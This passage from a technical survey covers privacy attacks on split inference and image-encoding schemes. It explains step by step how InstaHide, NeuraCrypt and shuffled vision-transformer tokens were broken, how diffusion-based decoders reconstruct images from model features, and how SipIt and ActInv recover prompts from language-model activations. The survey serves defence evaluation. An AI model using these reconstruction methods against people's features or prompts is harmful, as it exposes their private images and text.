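1. Take the absolute value of every encoding.
2. Train a network, on encodings the attackers made themselves, to tell whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time on new examples. Use its scores to sort the encodings into groups, one per private image.
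3. Train another network that compares an encoding with four members of a group, which raised the accuracy to 96%, and assign each encoding to exactly two groups.
4. Read the blending weights from the labels, which InstaHide blends with the same weights as the images.
5. Search for the private images that best explain all the encodings at once, treating the public photos as random noise.

Huang and colleagues had published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images with $k=6$, so each private image was part of 100 encodings. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour of computing. Carlini and colleagues checked a sample of these copies against originals they had obtained separately by breaking the random number generator in InstaHide's software.

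InstaHide's designers proposed two ways to strengthen it, and neither helped much. Blending in more public photos made the attack work better, because the sum of many photos is closer to the random noise that step 5 assumes. Releasing only one encoding per image rules out the grouping, but Carlini and colleagues found another attack that works when the attacker has the public photos. They trained an image generator to restore the signs, then subtracted the public photos that looked most like the mixture. With $k=4$, this identified all three public photos in 69 of 100 cases, which left a near-perfect copy of the private image.

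### NeuraCrypt and its position codes

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) is designed for a hospital that wants to publish X-rays for others to train on. The hospital cuts each image into patches and runs every patch through a network with secret random weights. It adds a vector $\delta_i$ that marks the patch's position $i$, applies one more layer, and shuffles the patches into a new random order for each image. The encoding is meant to let others train an accurate classifier while revealing little about the images to anyone who has only the encoded set.

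The shuffle hides less than it seems to, because the hospital uses the same position vectors for every image. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) multiplied the corresponding numbers in pairs of encoded patches and added up the products. The sum tends to be large for patches from the same position and close to zero for others, so an attacker can match patches by position across all the images without knowing any of the weights.

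They were attempting a public challenge by Yala and colleagues, in which the attacker gets the original images and their encodings and must match them. They began with a network that could tell, with about 70% accuracy, whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. Combining the patches of a whole image raised the accuracy to 98%, but this matched only about 2% of the images correctly because each image has thousands of wrong candidates. Lining up the patches raised the share of correct matches to about 50%, and repeating the procedure with the better matches raised it to 100%. On the challenge's 14,643 chest X-rays, this took under six hours on one machine.

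The attack matched the images to their encodings and recovered a working copy of the secret encoder. It did not reconstruct any pixels, since the attackers already had the images. The encoder has about 30 million parameters, and one image with its encoding supplies about half a million equations, so 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it. With the copy, an attacker can attack images that the hospital encodes later.

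Yala and colleagues replied, in a statement printed in the same paper, that the attack left their main challenge unsolved. In that challenge the attacker sees the encodings and other public X-rays, but none of the originals, which is how a hospital would use the scheme. They conceded that the current version is insecure when the attacker holds the originals, and had already reported that an attacker with enough pairs of originals and encodings can learn the encoder. In their tests without pairs, attack networks two and three times as wide as the encoder had errors of 4.53 and 4.57, so the extra width made no difference. Those tests give little evidence about how an attack of another design would perform.

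Carlini and colleagues answered that pairs are easy to get, because a patient can have a scan taken and ask for a copy. They agreed that, for now, NeuraCrypt is safe where only encodings are public. But a hospital cannot withdraw a dataset it has published, so an attack found ten years later would expose the same patients.

### Shuffled tokens in a vision transformer

Shuffling has also been proposed as a defence for split inference. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, which is a list of numbers. The common ViT-B/16 model uses 196 patches and 768 numbers per token. The transformer adds a learned position vector to each token, and then each of its blocks updates every token using all the others. These updates don't depend on token order, so a phone can shuffle the tokens before sending them and the server still returns the same label.

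Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, first tried an ordinary decoder. It arranges the 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order they arrive, and enlarges the grid into an image with convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions. Shuffling the tokens puts unrelated parts of the picture next to each other in the grid. SSIM averaged over all split points was 0.700 with the tokens in their original order and 0.246 with them shuffled, so shuffling would look like an effective defence if this were the only decoder tested.

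The 196 tokens can be ordered in about $10^{365}$ ways, far too many to try, but each token still contains information about its original position because the device, as in NeuraCrypt, adds the position vector before it shuffles. Leggio and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a token's original position. A single linear layer was almost always right in the early blocks but much less accurate in deep blocks, where a small transformer that processes all the tokens together still had high accuracy.

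Their attack, the Spatially Aligned Reconstruction Attack (SARA), has three parts:

- A position predictor gives each token a probability for each of the 196 places and puts it in the likeliest one. If several tokens claim the same place, the most confident prediction wins. The attacker trains the predictor on public images, shuffling the tokens and so knowing the right answers.
- A second network fills the places that remain empty, having learned to restore tokens that the attacker had deleted.
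- An ordinary convolutional decoder turns the restored grid into an image.

Leggio and colleagues describe SARA's scores on shuffled tokens as comparable to its scores on unshuffled tokens, which averaged 0.700. They plot the shuffled-token scores but don't list the numbers.

Sending fewer tokens protects better because it removes information. The device can drop tokens at random or merge similar ones after each block. If it removes 40 per block and sends the result after the fourth, 36 of the 196 remain. With tokens removed this way, SARA's reconstructions from ViT-B/16 became much worse, but only at late split points. For MAE-B/16, which has the same architecture but learned by filling in missing parts of images, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every split point.

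Leggio and colleagues then proposed a defence that deals with the cause. They removed the position vectors from the phone's part of the network and retrained that part, block by block, to reproduce the original model's answers. They then retrained all of SARA on the new features. With shuffling, the SSIM for ViT-B/16 stayed below 0.4. For MAE-B/16 it rose from 0.384 at the second block to 0.501 at the eighth, because that model learns how parts of a picture fit together even without position vectors. Also training the phone's part against a position predictor reduced MAE-B/16's eighth-block SSIM to 0.377, but the same step lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

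SARA still restores the token order first and then the image. An attacker who knows about the new defence could instead train one transformer to go directly from unordered tokens to pixels, so the figures below 0.4 apply to SARA, not to every attacker.

### The case for imperfect defences

Designers who test only against known attacks have practical reasons. Cryptographic methods let a server compute on data it cannot read, but Liu and colleagues note in *From Split to Share* that these methods are too slow when an answer is needed quickly. A developer may have to choose between an imperfect defence and none. Testing with an off-the-shelf decoder takes little effort, and if the decoder succeeds, the developer knows at once that the defence is useless.

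A defence that fails against the strongest attacker can still make attacks require more data or computing. SARA needs three networks trained anew for each split point, and Leggio and colleagues trained them on a quarter of ImageNet's training images. The attack on NeuraCrypt needs originals, and the one on single InstaHide encodings needs the public photos. Many attackers will run published code and give up when it fails.

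Ren and colleagues designed DecoyFace to mislead attackers, arguing that a visibly distorted reconstruction reveals the defence and invites a better attack. Their system mixes another person's features into those it sends, so that the attacker reconstructs a convincing picture of the wrong face. They tested it with two decoders on LFW, a standard set of face photos. Of the reconstructions that a detector accepted as faces, 2.93% from one decoder and 0.74% from the other led to the right person. The disguise works less well against an attacker who can query the encoder, as theirs can, because that attacker can send in a known face and see that the result doesn't match.

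Ren and colleagues also tested seven earlier defences for face recognition on the same photos, using a U-Net, which maps features to an image in one pass, and a generative decoder. Four of the defences leaked the person's identity in almost every reconstruction with either decoder. Two others, MinusFace and FracFace, leaked it in 83.6% and 96.0% of the valid faces from the U-Net, but in 38.3% and 59.5% of those from the generative decoder. Testing with the generative decoder alone would have made both look much safer. Ren and colleagues still mark both as protecting privacy in their summary. Neither decoder produced a valid face from the seventh defence, FaceObfuscator.

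Cryptographers usually abandon a cipher at the first sign of weakness because attacks only improve. Carlini and colleagues want the same rule for privacy schemes. The rule also suits split inference, since a curious server can store features and reconstruct the inputs once someone publishes a better decoder.

*DiffusedSplitFed* (Shiranthika and Saeedi, November 2026) is a good example of current practice. Five clients, standing in for hospitals, jointly train a network that outlines structures in medical images. In the lightest version, the client adds random noise to its features, passes them through a small denoising network and sends the result. The attacks used decoders trained on the protected features together with the original images. For photos of skin lesions, the PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 20.8 to 16.2 dB and the SSIM from 0.84 to 0.69. The outlines were as accurate as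 before, or slightly more so.

These decoders saw only features from the first of ten rounds of training, and Shiranthika and Saeedi say they tested no adaptive attack across rounds. They list other gaps, including attackers who know the denoising network and decoders of other designs. The gap across rounds could matter a great deal because each client goes through its images 12 times per round, so the server receives up to 120 noisy versions of every picture. The amount of noise varies at random from batch to batch, and under the published settings a tenth of the batches keep at least 95% of the features' original strength. An attacker could expect about 12 versions of each picture at that strength and could look for them by grouping features that come from the same picture, as in the attack on InstaHide. Random flips, rotations and colour changes would make the grouping harder.

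The denoising network is also trained to restore the original features, so features from later rounds may be easier to invert than those from the first.

### What a fair test requires

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to state precisely and falsifiably what a scheme hides and from whom. "Shuffling protects the image" is too vague to test. A designer could instead claim that a server which knows the encoder and has 300,000 public images cannot reconstruct photos with an SSIM above 0.3. SARA would have refuted that claim.

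The testers then need an attacker adapted to the defence. At minimum, they should train a standard decoder on the protected features, as Vepakomma and colleagues did. They should also look for a way to undo each operation in the defence, such as taking the absolute value when signs are flipped or predicting positions when tokens are shuffled. They should give the decoder everything the device releases, including labels and repeated transmissions.

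Testing with attacks of different designs is more informative than testing with larger versions of one attack. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) compares a new attack, SDAR, with an older one, PCAT, on features from the seventh level of a CIFAR-10 image classifier. In both attacks, the server only observes the training. PCAT's mean squared error was 0.0947 and SDAR's was 0.0247. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform image of the average colour has an error of about 0.06, so a designer who ran only PCAT would have concluded that these features reveal nothing.

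A failed attack needs a control as well as the baseline guess, because the decoder may be poor. As a control, Leggio and colleagues ran their ordinary decoder on tokens in the right order, and it reached 0.700. Testers can generally give the decoder the secret itself, such as the order of the tokens or the signs of the pixels. If it still fails, they can't conclude anything about the defence from its failure without the secret.

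Designers should report how many pairs and how much computing the attacker had, and should include the best reconstructions as well as the average. They can also publish protected data for others to attack. The teams behind InstaHide and NeuraCrypt both did so, which let outsiders test their claims on data the designers had chosen.

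## Generative decoders and the features of large vision models

The attackers who broke NeuraCrypt and token shuffling succeeded because they knew how the defences worked. A pretrained image generator instead gives an attacker detailed knowledge of what photos look like. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search relied only on the assumptions that images are smooth and normally bright. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator that anyone can download, learned from a huge collection of pictures what fur, brick and hands look like, and a decoder can use that knowledge.

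The published encoders that products reuse are now often large general-purpose vision models, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, or DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled pictures. An attacker who builds a decoder for one of these models can use it against every product that sends the same features.

### Steering a generator with the features

DRAG, by Lei and colleagues, is a white-box search that uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 where earlier searches used a smoothness penalty. Like the music generator described earlier, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of its output and produces it by removing noise in many steps. Write $u_t$ for the noisy compressed picture at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta(u_t)$ for the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $\alpha_t$ for the share of clean signal, which grows towards 1 as the steps proceed. Each step of the attack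 goes as follows:

1. Subtract the estimated noise to get a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{u}_0 = \frac{u_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(u_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

2. Decompress this guess into an image, run the image through the encoder, and measure how far its features lie from the captured ones.
3. Compute how a small change in $u_t$ would reduce that mismatch.
4. Take the generator's next denoising step. Such a step normally adds a little fresh random noise. DRAG turns that noise towards the direction that reduces the mismatch and rescales it to the length random noise would have.
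5. Put a little noise back and repeat the step several times before moving on, because one correction is too weak for a complicated encoder.

The encoder processes the guess instead of the noisy picture because it was trained on clean images, so its response to noise would be a poor guide.

Lei and colleagues attacked CLIP-ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, two vision transformers with 12 layers, and CLIP-RN50, a convolutional version of CLIP that they split after each of five blocks. They compared DRAG with three other searches, which differ mainly in what they assume about images. The test used only 30 images, ten from each of two sets of everyday photos and ten from a set of faces. The table gives LPIPS, where a lower score means the reconstruction is closer to the original image.

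| Search | Knowledge of images | CLIP-ViT, layer 0 | CLIP-ViT, layer 6 | CLIP-ViT, layer 12 | DINOv2, layer 12 | CLIP-RN50, block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Smoothness | 0.071 | 0.261 | 0.590 | 0.568 | 0.501 |
| LM | Built-in preferences of an untrained network | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.341 |
| GLASS | A generator trained on faces or on ImageNet | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.579 | 0.408 | 0.422 |
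| DRAG | Stable Diffusion | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.186 | 0.144 | 0.223 |

At layer 0 the features determine almost every pixel, and LM beats both generators. A generator can even make reconstruction worse there, because every picture it produces has to pass through its compressed format. At layer 12 the three older attacks score about 0.6 on CLIP-ViT, while DRAG scores 0.186. Judged by the older attacks, splitting CLIP at its last layer looked fairly safe.

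A second experiment shows how much of this gain depends on the generator's knowledge. Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The score barely changed at layer 3, from 0.037 to 0.043, but rose from 0.186 to 0.494 at layer 12. The captured features were the same in both runs, so the deeper the split point, the more the result depended on the attacker's prior knowledge of pictures.

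Lei and colleagues also tried DRAG on defended features from layer 12. DISCO, a defence that deletes some of the feature channels, initially blocked the attack, with an LPIPS of 0.745 when half the channels were deleted. But the deleted channels have unusually small values, and an attacker who ignored them when comparing features got 0.378. NoPeek at its strongest setting gave 0.384, so both defences still made the reconstructions clearly worse. *TrustCLIP* (2026) goes further by training a small extra layer on CLIP against a generative decoder, as the *Privacy Adversarial Network* trained against a one-pass decoder. This protection reduces accuracy more on reading text and counting objects than on recognising what a scene shows, as one would expect, since reading and counting depend on the fine detail that the layer removes.

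### Searching inside a face generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a different kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. GLASS searches for the list whose picture has features matching the observed ones. The search can only find pictures the GAN can produce, which may not include a particular stranger's face.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, widened the search with a method called progressive feature optimisation. They split StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on faces, into a chain of blocks. The early blocks set a face's overall look, and the later ones add details. The attack first finds the best input, as GLASS does. It then passes that input through the first block and adjusts the block's output directly, so that the final image better matches the captured features. It repeats this at each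 later block. At every block, it limits how far the output may move from its starting values.

Against a ResNet-18 classifier of small face photos, the method reached a PSNR of 33.1, 27.4 and 21.8 dB at three increasingly deep split points, compared with 29.3, 25.5 and 20.3 dB for GLASS. At the deepest split point, the block-by-block stage improved both PSNR and LPIPS only with the limit on movement. The attack without this stage had a PSNR of 18.2 dB and an LPIPS of 0.301. Adding the stage without the limit raised PSNR slightly, to 18.7 dB, but worsened LPIPS to 0.348, presumably because the search drifted away from believable faces. Adding it with the limit gave 21.8 dB and 0.223.

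The generator in these runs was trained on photos of other people from the same collection as the private faces. When Qiu and colleagues trained it on a different face collection, the attack lost 1.2 dB at the first split point, 2.5 dB at the second and 2.9 dB at the third. DRAG showed the same dependence on prior knowledge with the bedroom model. The method is also slow, taking 20,000 optimisation steps in the standard setting.

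### Alignment, then one step of refinement

FIA-Flow, which Ren and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is the generative decoder they used on AlexNet's late convolutional layer. It needs neither the encoder's weights nor a search. To train it, the researchers drew 4,096 ImageNet photos at random, less than 0.32% of the training set, and queried the encoder for each photo's features. They then trained in two stages.

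The alignment stage is a network that turns features into an output $u_s$ in the compressed format of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Training reduces the squared difference between $u_s$ and the true compressed photo $u_x$, plus the absolute pixel error after decompression. The output has roughly the right layout but is blurred.

The refinement stage starts from $u_s$, where an ordinary generator starts from noise. It draws a straight line from the blurred version to the true one, $u_t = (1-t)\,u_s + t\,u_x$, and trains a network $v$ to predict the direction $u_x - u_s$ from any point on it. Because the start is already close to the target, the attack takes the whole distance in one step:

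$$\hat{u} = u_s + v(u_s, 0).$$

The network is Stable Diffusion itself with its weights frozen and a small trainable adjustment added.

That training target alone would not make the picture sharp, because under squared error the single step would land on the blurred average of all photos that share the same $u_s$. Ren and colleagues add two terms to the training, absolute pixel error and LPIPS, and LPIPS penalises blur. A comparison by Perera and colleagues fits this account. Their own decoder trains without a perceptual term. Limited to one step on ConvNeXt features, it scored 21.87 dB with an LPIPS of 0.421, while FIA-Flow scored 21.86 dB and 0.201. The perceptual term rewards texture whose features in another network are similar to the original's, which is a weaker requirement than getting the texture right. FIA-Flow is also trained on one of the measures later used to evaluate it.

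Ren and colleagues tested on 1,000 other ImageNet photos. The table compares the alignment stage alone with the full method. "Recognised" is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, ResNet-50, labels correctly.

| Encoder and layer | PSNR, alignment only | PSNR, full method | Recognised, alignment only | Recognised, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, late convolution | 20.46 | 20.64 | 5.7% | 28.8% |
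| ResNet-50, early | 29.86 | 30.01 | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, late | 20.36 | 20.31 | 4.4% | 36.8% |
| Swin-B | 26.64 | 27.29 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| YOLO11n (object detector) | 20.56 | 20.90 | 4.1% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B, last block | 19.92 | 20.13 | 9.2% | 42.8% |

On AlexNet, the refinement lowers the mean squared error by about 4%, and the classifier is correct five times as often. On the late ResNet-50 layer, the error rises slightly while recognition rises eightfold. The mismatch between error and recognition is larger for an older search on AlexNet. It scored 15.45 dB and had more than three times the squared error of the alignment stage, but the classifier recognised 16.1% of its images, compared with 5.7% for the alignment stage.

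Perera and colleagues retrained both versions on a larger set of images and five newer encoders and found the same pattern. On ConvNeXt, the two versions differed by only 0.07 dB, but CLIP classified 45.1% of reconstructions the same way as the originals with alignment alone and 77.5% with the full method.

As in the two-pixel example, the blur has lower squared error. The expected squared error of a photo drawn at random from all those that share the captured features is exactly twice that of their average, or 3 dB worse.

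The attack needs little data. With 128 pairs, the classifier still recognised 27.7% of the reconstructions from the late ResNet-50 layer. Defences helped only modestly at the early layer, where the attacker trained on defended features, with recognition falling from 71.3% to 62.2% under NoPeek with added noise and to 59.0% under DISCO.

### Two scores from a vision-language model

To measure what a person could learn from a reconstruction, Ren and colleagues built two scores on a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. In their procedure, GPT-4o-mini describes the original and the reconstruction separately, following a prompt that asks for the scene, the objects, any readable text and any private elements such as faces or number plates. The first score, LVLM-C, is the percentage of pairs of descriptions that the model then classifies as consistent. The second,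 LVLM-PL, is the similarity of the two descriptions according to BERTScore, which uses the features of a language model to match each word of one text with the most similar word of the other, and averages the similarities.

The description-similarity score varies little, with averages across all the encoders running from 0.855, for images recognised 0.1% of the time, to 0.929. On AlexNet, the 2014 search scored 0.860 with images that the classifier never recognised, while the best method scored 0.900. A score of 0.860 is therefore close to the score for recovering nothing, though a reader who assumes the scale starts at 0 would take it for a severe leak. Two English descriptions written to the same instructions share much of their vocabulary whatever the pictures show. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a similar baseline for reconstructing text from brain scans. When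 they gave the system random numbers in place of the scans, its BERTScore was still about 0.79. Ren and colleagues report no such baseline, though they could have measured one by comparing descriptions of unrelated photos.

The consistency score uses more of its range, but its level depends on which model acts as judge. On AlexNet, the full method scored 16.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 63.0% with another vision-language model, Qwen2-VL. On the early ResNet-50 layer, GPT-4o-mini gave FIA-Flow 70.1% and an older search method 39.9%, while Qwen2-VL gave them 97.5% and 97.3%. Qwen2-VL may be better at recognising fine detail, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but it is at least as likely to have a looser standard of consistency, since a judge that recognises finer detail should also notice more differences. FIA-Flow came first under both judges on nearly every encoder, so the score can be used to rank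 attacks, but it varies too much between judges to be a reliable leakage rate.

The score also does not track whether a reconstruction reveals private information. In one published example, the original shows people at an outdoor sports event in shirts with the logos of Texas A&M University and the company Reliant Energy. The logos could help identify the people, but the description of the reconstruction mentions neither. The judge still rated the reconstruction "consistent" because both pictures show groups at athletic events. For a photo of a sailing ship, the same judge rejected one reconstruction because of its atmosphere and waves, which could not identify anyone.

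### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

Suppose the features encode that a car has a number plate but not which characters are on it. A one-pass decoder returns a grey smear, while a generator returns a sharp plate with invented characters. The generator's image looks like a far worse leak, but it gives the attacker no more information about the plate.

Refining a reconstruction after the features have left the phone cannot add information about the photo. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make this argument in *Phantom Evidence* for scientific uses of generative AI in general. It applies directly to FIA-Flow, whose refinement stage receives only the output of the alignment stage, so the refined pictures can't contain more information about the original than that output did. Their higher recognition rate is still genuine, because a guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is right 0.1%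 of the time. The blurred version already contained the class, but in a form that a classifier trained on sharp photos could not read. The rate is no evidence that the particular pattern of the dog's coat is accurate.

The surest check is to run the decoder without the signal. Researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain scans learned to do this after the generators had misled them. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, shuffled the recorded values so that they no longer had any connection with the pictures people had viewed. They generated five images for each picture and kept the best match, a selection procedure taken from an earlier study, and the results still looked convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa express the lesson as a ratio:

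$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{convincing} \mid \text{target recovered})}{\Pr(\text{convincing} \mid \text{target not recovered})}.$$

If 90% of correct reconstructions look convincing and 45% of wrong ones do too, a convincing picture only doubles the odds that it is right. For split inference, the equivalent control is to give the decoder the features of a different photo and score its output against the original. Using a random photo tests whether the features carry any information about the original, while using a photo of the same kind, such as another face, tests whether they carry its individual detail. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) explains that the second test matters because a strong generator drifts towards a typical picture of the right category as the signal weakens, and such a picture still does well on many automatic scores.

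Drawing several samples from the same features is another check. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model on features and generated repeatedly from one set of them. They assumed that whatever stayed the same across the samples was in the features and whatever changed was not. Perera and colleagues draw five samples per photo and report the average score. FIA-Flow can't be tested this way because it adds no randomness and returns the same picture every time. Agreement between samples can also come from the generator. If nearly every car interior it learned from had the steering wheel on the left, all the samples will show it there, whether or not the features encode its position.

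An attacker or tester with access to the encoder can also pass the reconstruction back through it and compare the resulting features with the captured ones. On ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues measured a cosine distance of 0.052 for their own decoder, 0.054 for FIA-Flow and 0.208 for a one-pass decoder. The comparison exposes invented details that contradict the captured features, but not those that leave the features unchanged. If two number plates produce the same features, a reconstruction showing either one passes.

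The most convincing evidence that features leak their input is a reconstructed detail that the generator could hardly have guessed. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) judges attacks on vision-language models by whether text-recognition software can read short secrets in the reconstructed image. The chance of guessing a random six-digit code is one in a million, so recovering a single code is stronger evidence than producing many realistic landscapes.

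Counting objects is a weaker measure, at least in the form Ren and colleagues chose. They run an object detector on the original and the reconstruction, and report the share of the original's objects that it finds in the same place in the reconstruction. For the early ResNet-50 layer, the share was 69.0%, compared with 56.0% for the alignment stage alone. Objects that appear only in the reconstruction, such as a backpack that a rival search added to one of their baseball pictures, do not lower the score.

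### A convincing wrong face

Measured by reconstruction error, a wrong face counts as a success for privacy because the attacker failed to recover the right one. But it may be a privacy failure for the person whose face appears. A sharp face gives viewers no sign that the identity is uncertain, as a blurred one would. A generator trained only on faces makes this worse because it produces a clear face however little information the features contain.

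If an attacker reconstructs 1,000 faces sharp enough to compare with a photo database, and 300 of them lead to the right person, those 300 people have lost their privacy. The other 700 pictures may each resemble somebody who was never in front of the camera, and the attacker can't tell which group a picture belongs to. A stranger may then have to convince an investigator or a jealous partner that they were never there. The *DecoyFace* defence produces such errors on purpose by steering reconstructions towards another identity. If that identity belongs to a real person, the defence protects the user by moving the risk to that person.

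Even without an attacker, someone who checks a camera's alert by reconstructing the scene, the use Perera and colleagues have in mind, could be misled in the same way. Before their decoder generates the picture, it estimates how widely the possible images differ at each position and uses that estimate to set the starting noise. An operator could display the estimate beside the picture so that the viewer knows when the face is uncertain.

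## Text recovered from the activations of language models

A reconstructed prompt can match the original exactly because a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B one of about 128,000. This leaves less room for error than with images, where a generator can return a sharp picture of the wrong face and the attacker may have no way to notice. As with a picture, an attacker who has the encoder can check a candidate text by running it through the encoder and comparing the activations.

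### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

In split inference with a language model, the device looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It runs the first few blocks of the model on these embeddings and sends the server one feature vector per token. Most chat models are causal, meaning the features at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore work out the first token without knowing the rest.

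In a toy example, the vocabulary has three letters, a, b and c, with embeddings 1, 2 and 4. At each position, the encoder outputs the letter's embedding plus half of the previous output, so for the prompt "a b" the device sends 1 and then 2.5. The attacker tries all three letters at the first position and gets 1, 2 and 4. The device sent 1, so the first letter is a. At the second position, the letters a, b and c would give 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so the second letter is b.

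Recovering a two-letter prompt this way takes at most six trials, while there are nine possible prompts. The difference grows quickly with length. A 20-letter prompt takes at most 60 trials, although 3.5 billion such prompts exist. A prompt of ten tokens from Mistral's vocabulary takes at most 320,000 trials, compared with about $10^{45}$ possible prompts. The procedure works only if different tokens after the same beginning always produce different features.

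### Why two prompts almost never share their features

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the map from a prompt to the model's features at the last token, which depend on the whole prompt, is almost always injective, meaning that different prompts give different features. The theorem covers causal transformers whose components are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has and functions with a kink, such as ReLU, lack. If the developer draws the starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and trains for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one the map is injective on all prompts within the model's length limit.

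The argument starts with two fixed prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the distance between their features $r$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. With two weights, for example, $h = (w_1 - w_2)^2$ is zero only on a diagonal line, and a random point in the plane lands on that line with probability zero. To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need just one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, they choose weights that pass that token's embedding through. If the prompts differ earlier, they choose weights that make an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position.

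The number of prompt pairs is finite, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient step cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume, so training does not create collisions either.

The theorem does not specify how far apart the features of two prompts are. It also assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, which computers cannot store. The last-token features of Llama-3-8B are 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than feature vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. These collisions don't protect users of split inference, because most of those prompts are gibberish and the server receives a vector for every token, not just the last.

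von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and spelled out what the proof leaves out. Clipped gradients and low-precision training both fall outside it.

To test whether real models keep prompts apart, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token features of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest features and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collision. However, von Strauss found that the features themselves grow with depth and that the separation stays roughly constant after rescaling, so the growing distances do not mean that deeper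 layers separate prompts better.

### SipIt, and what noise and rounding do to it

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the letter-by-letter procedure into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the encoder's weights and the features at every position. At each position it uses gradients to choose promising tokens, runs each one through the encoder after the text recovered so far, and accepts the first whose features lie within a small tolerance of the captured ones. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 65 minutes. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits such features is handling the user's text and should have the legal duties that come with it. Recovering a prompt from the last token's features alone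 is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Noise can defeat the search if it is large enough. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the features that any two tokens would produce after the same beginning. SipIt still recovers the right token if the noise vector $e$ satisfies

$$\lVert e \rVert < \Delta/2.$$

In the toy example the smallest gap at the second position is 1, so an error below 0.5 cannot change the answer.

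That guarantee covers even the most damaging noise, and random noise interferes much less with recovery. If a device adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ numbers, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. But a wrong token is closer than the right one only if the noise component in the direction from the right token's features to the wrong one's exceeds half the distance between them. That component is typically about $\sigma$, which for 4,096 numbers is 64 times smaller than the whole vector. An attacker who picks the closest token can therefore tolerate far more random noise than the guarantee covers.

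Rounding can merge tokens. If the toy encoder rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 4, then b and c both give 4 at the second position, and no attacker can tell them apart there. von Strauss showed that rounding to a step size $\delta$ cannot cause a collision if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between the features of any two prompts in the set. In tests on up to 100,000 texts with LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, rounding the features to 8 bits caused no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers.

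Nikolaou and colleagues tested rounded weights instead of rounded features. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts while trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. If the attacker has the same rounded weights, this is weak evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, because the attacker can recompute the rounded network's features.

### Searching for the whole prompt at once

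Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, attack all positions together. Their method, ActInv, is a search like the one that He and colleagues ran on images, but a token cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. ActInv therefore adjusts the embeddings, which are continuous, and converts them to tokens at the end:

1. Start with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, one for each position.
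2. Run them through the device's blocks and measure the cosine distance between the result and the captured features.
3. Adjust all the embeddings to reduce that distance, and repeat for 2,000 steps.
4. Replace each embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary.

Fan and colleagues cite the injectivity theorem as a foundation for this search. But the theorem covers only sequences of real tokens, and ActInv searches through arbitrary vectors between them. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the components of a transformer are not injective on continuous inputs, so a vector that corresponds to no token could also reproduce the captured features. The last step can then pick the wrong token, which an attacker can detect by running the recovered text through the encoder.

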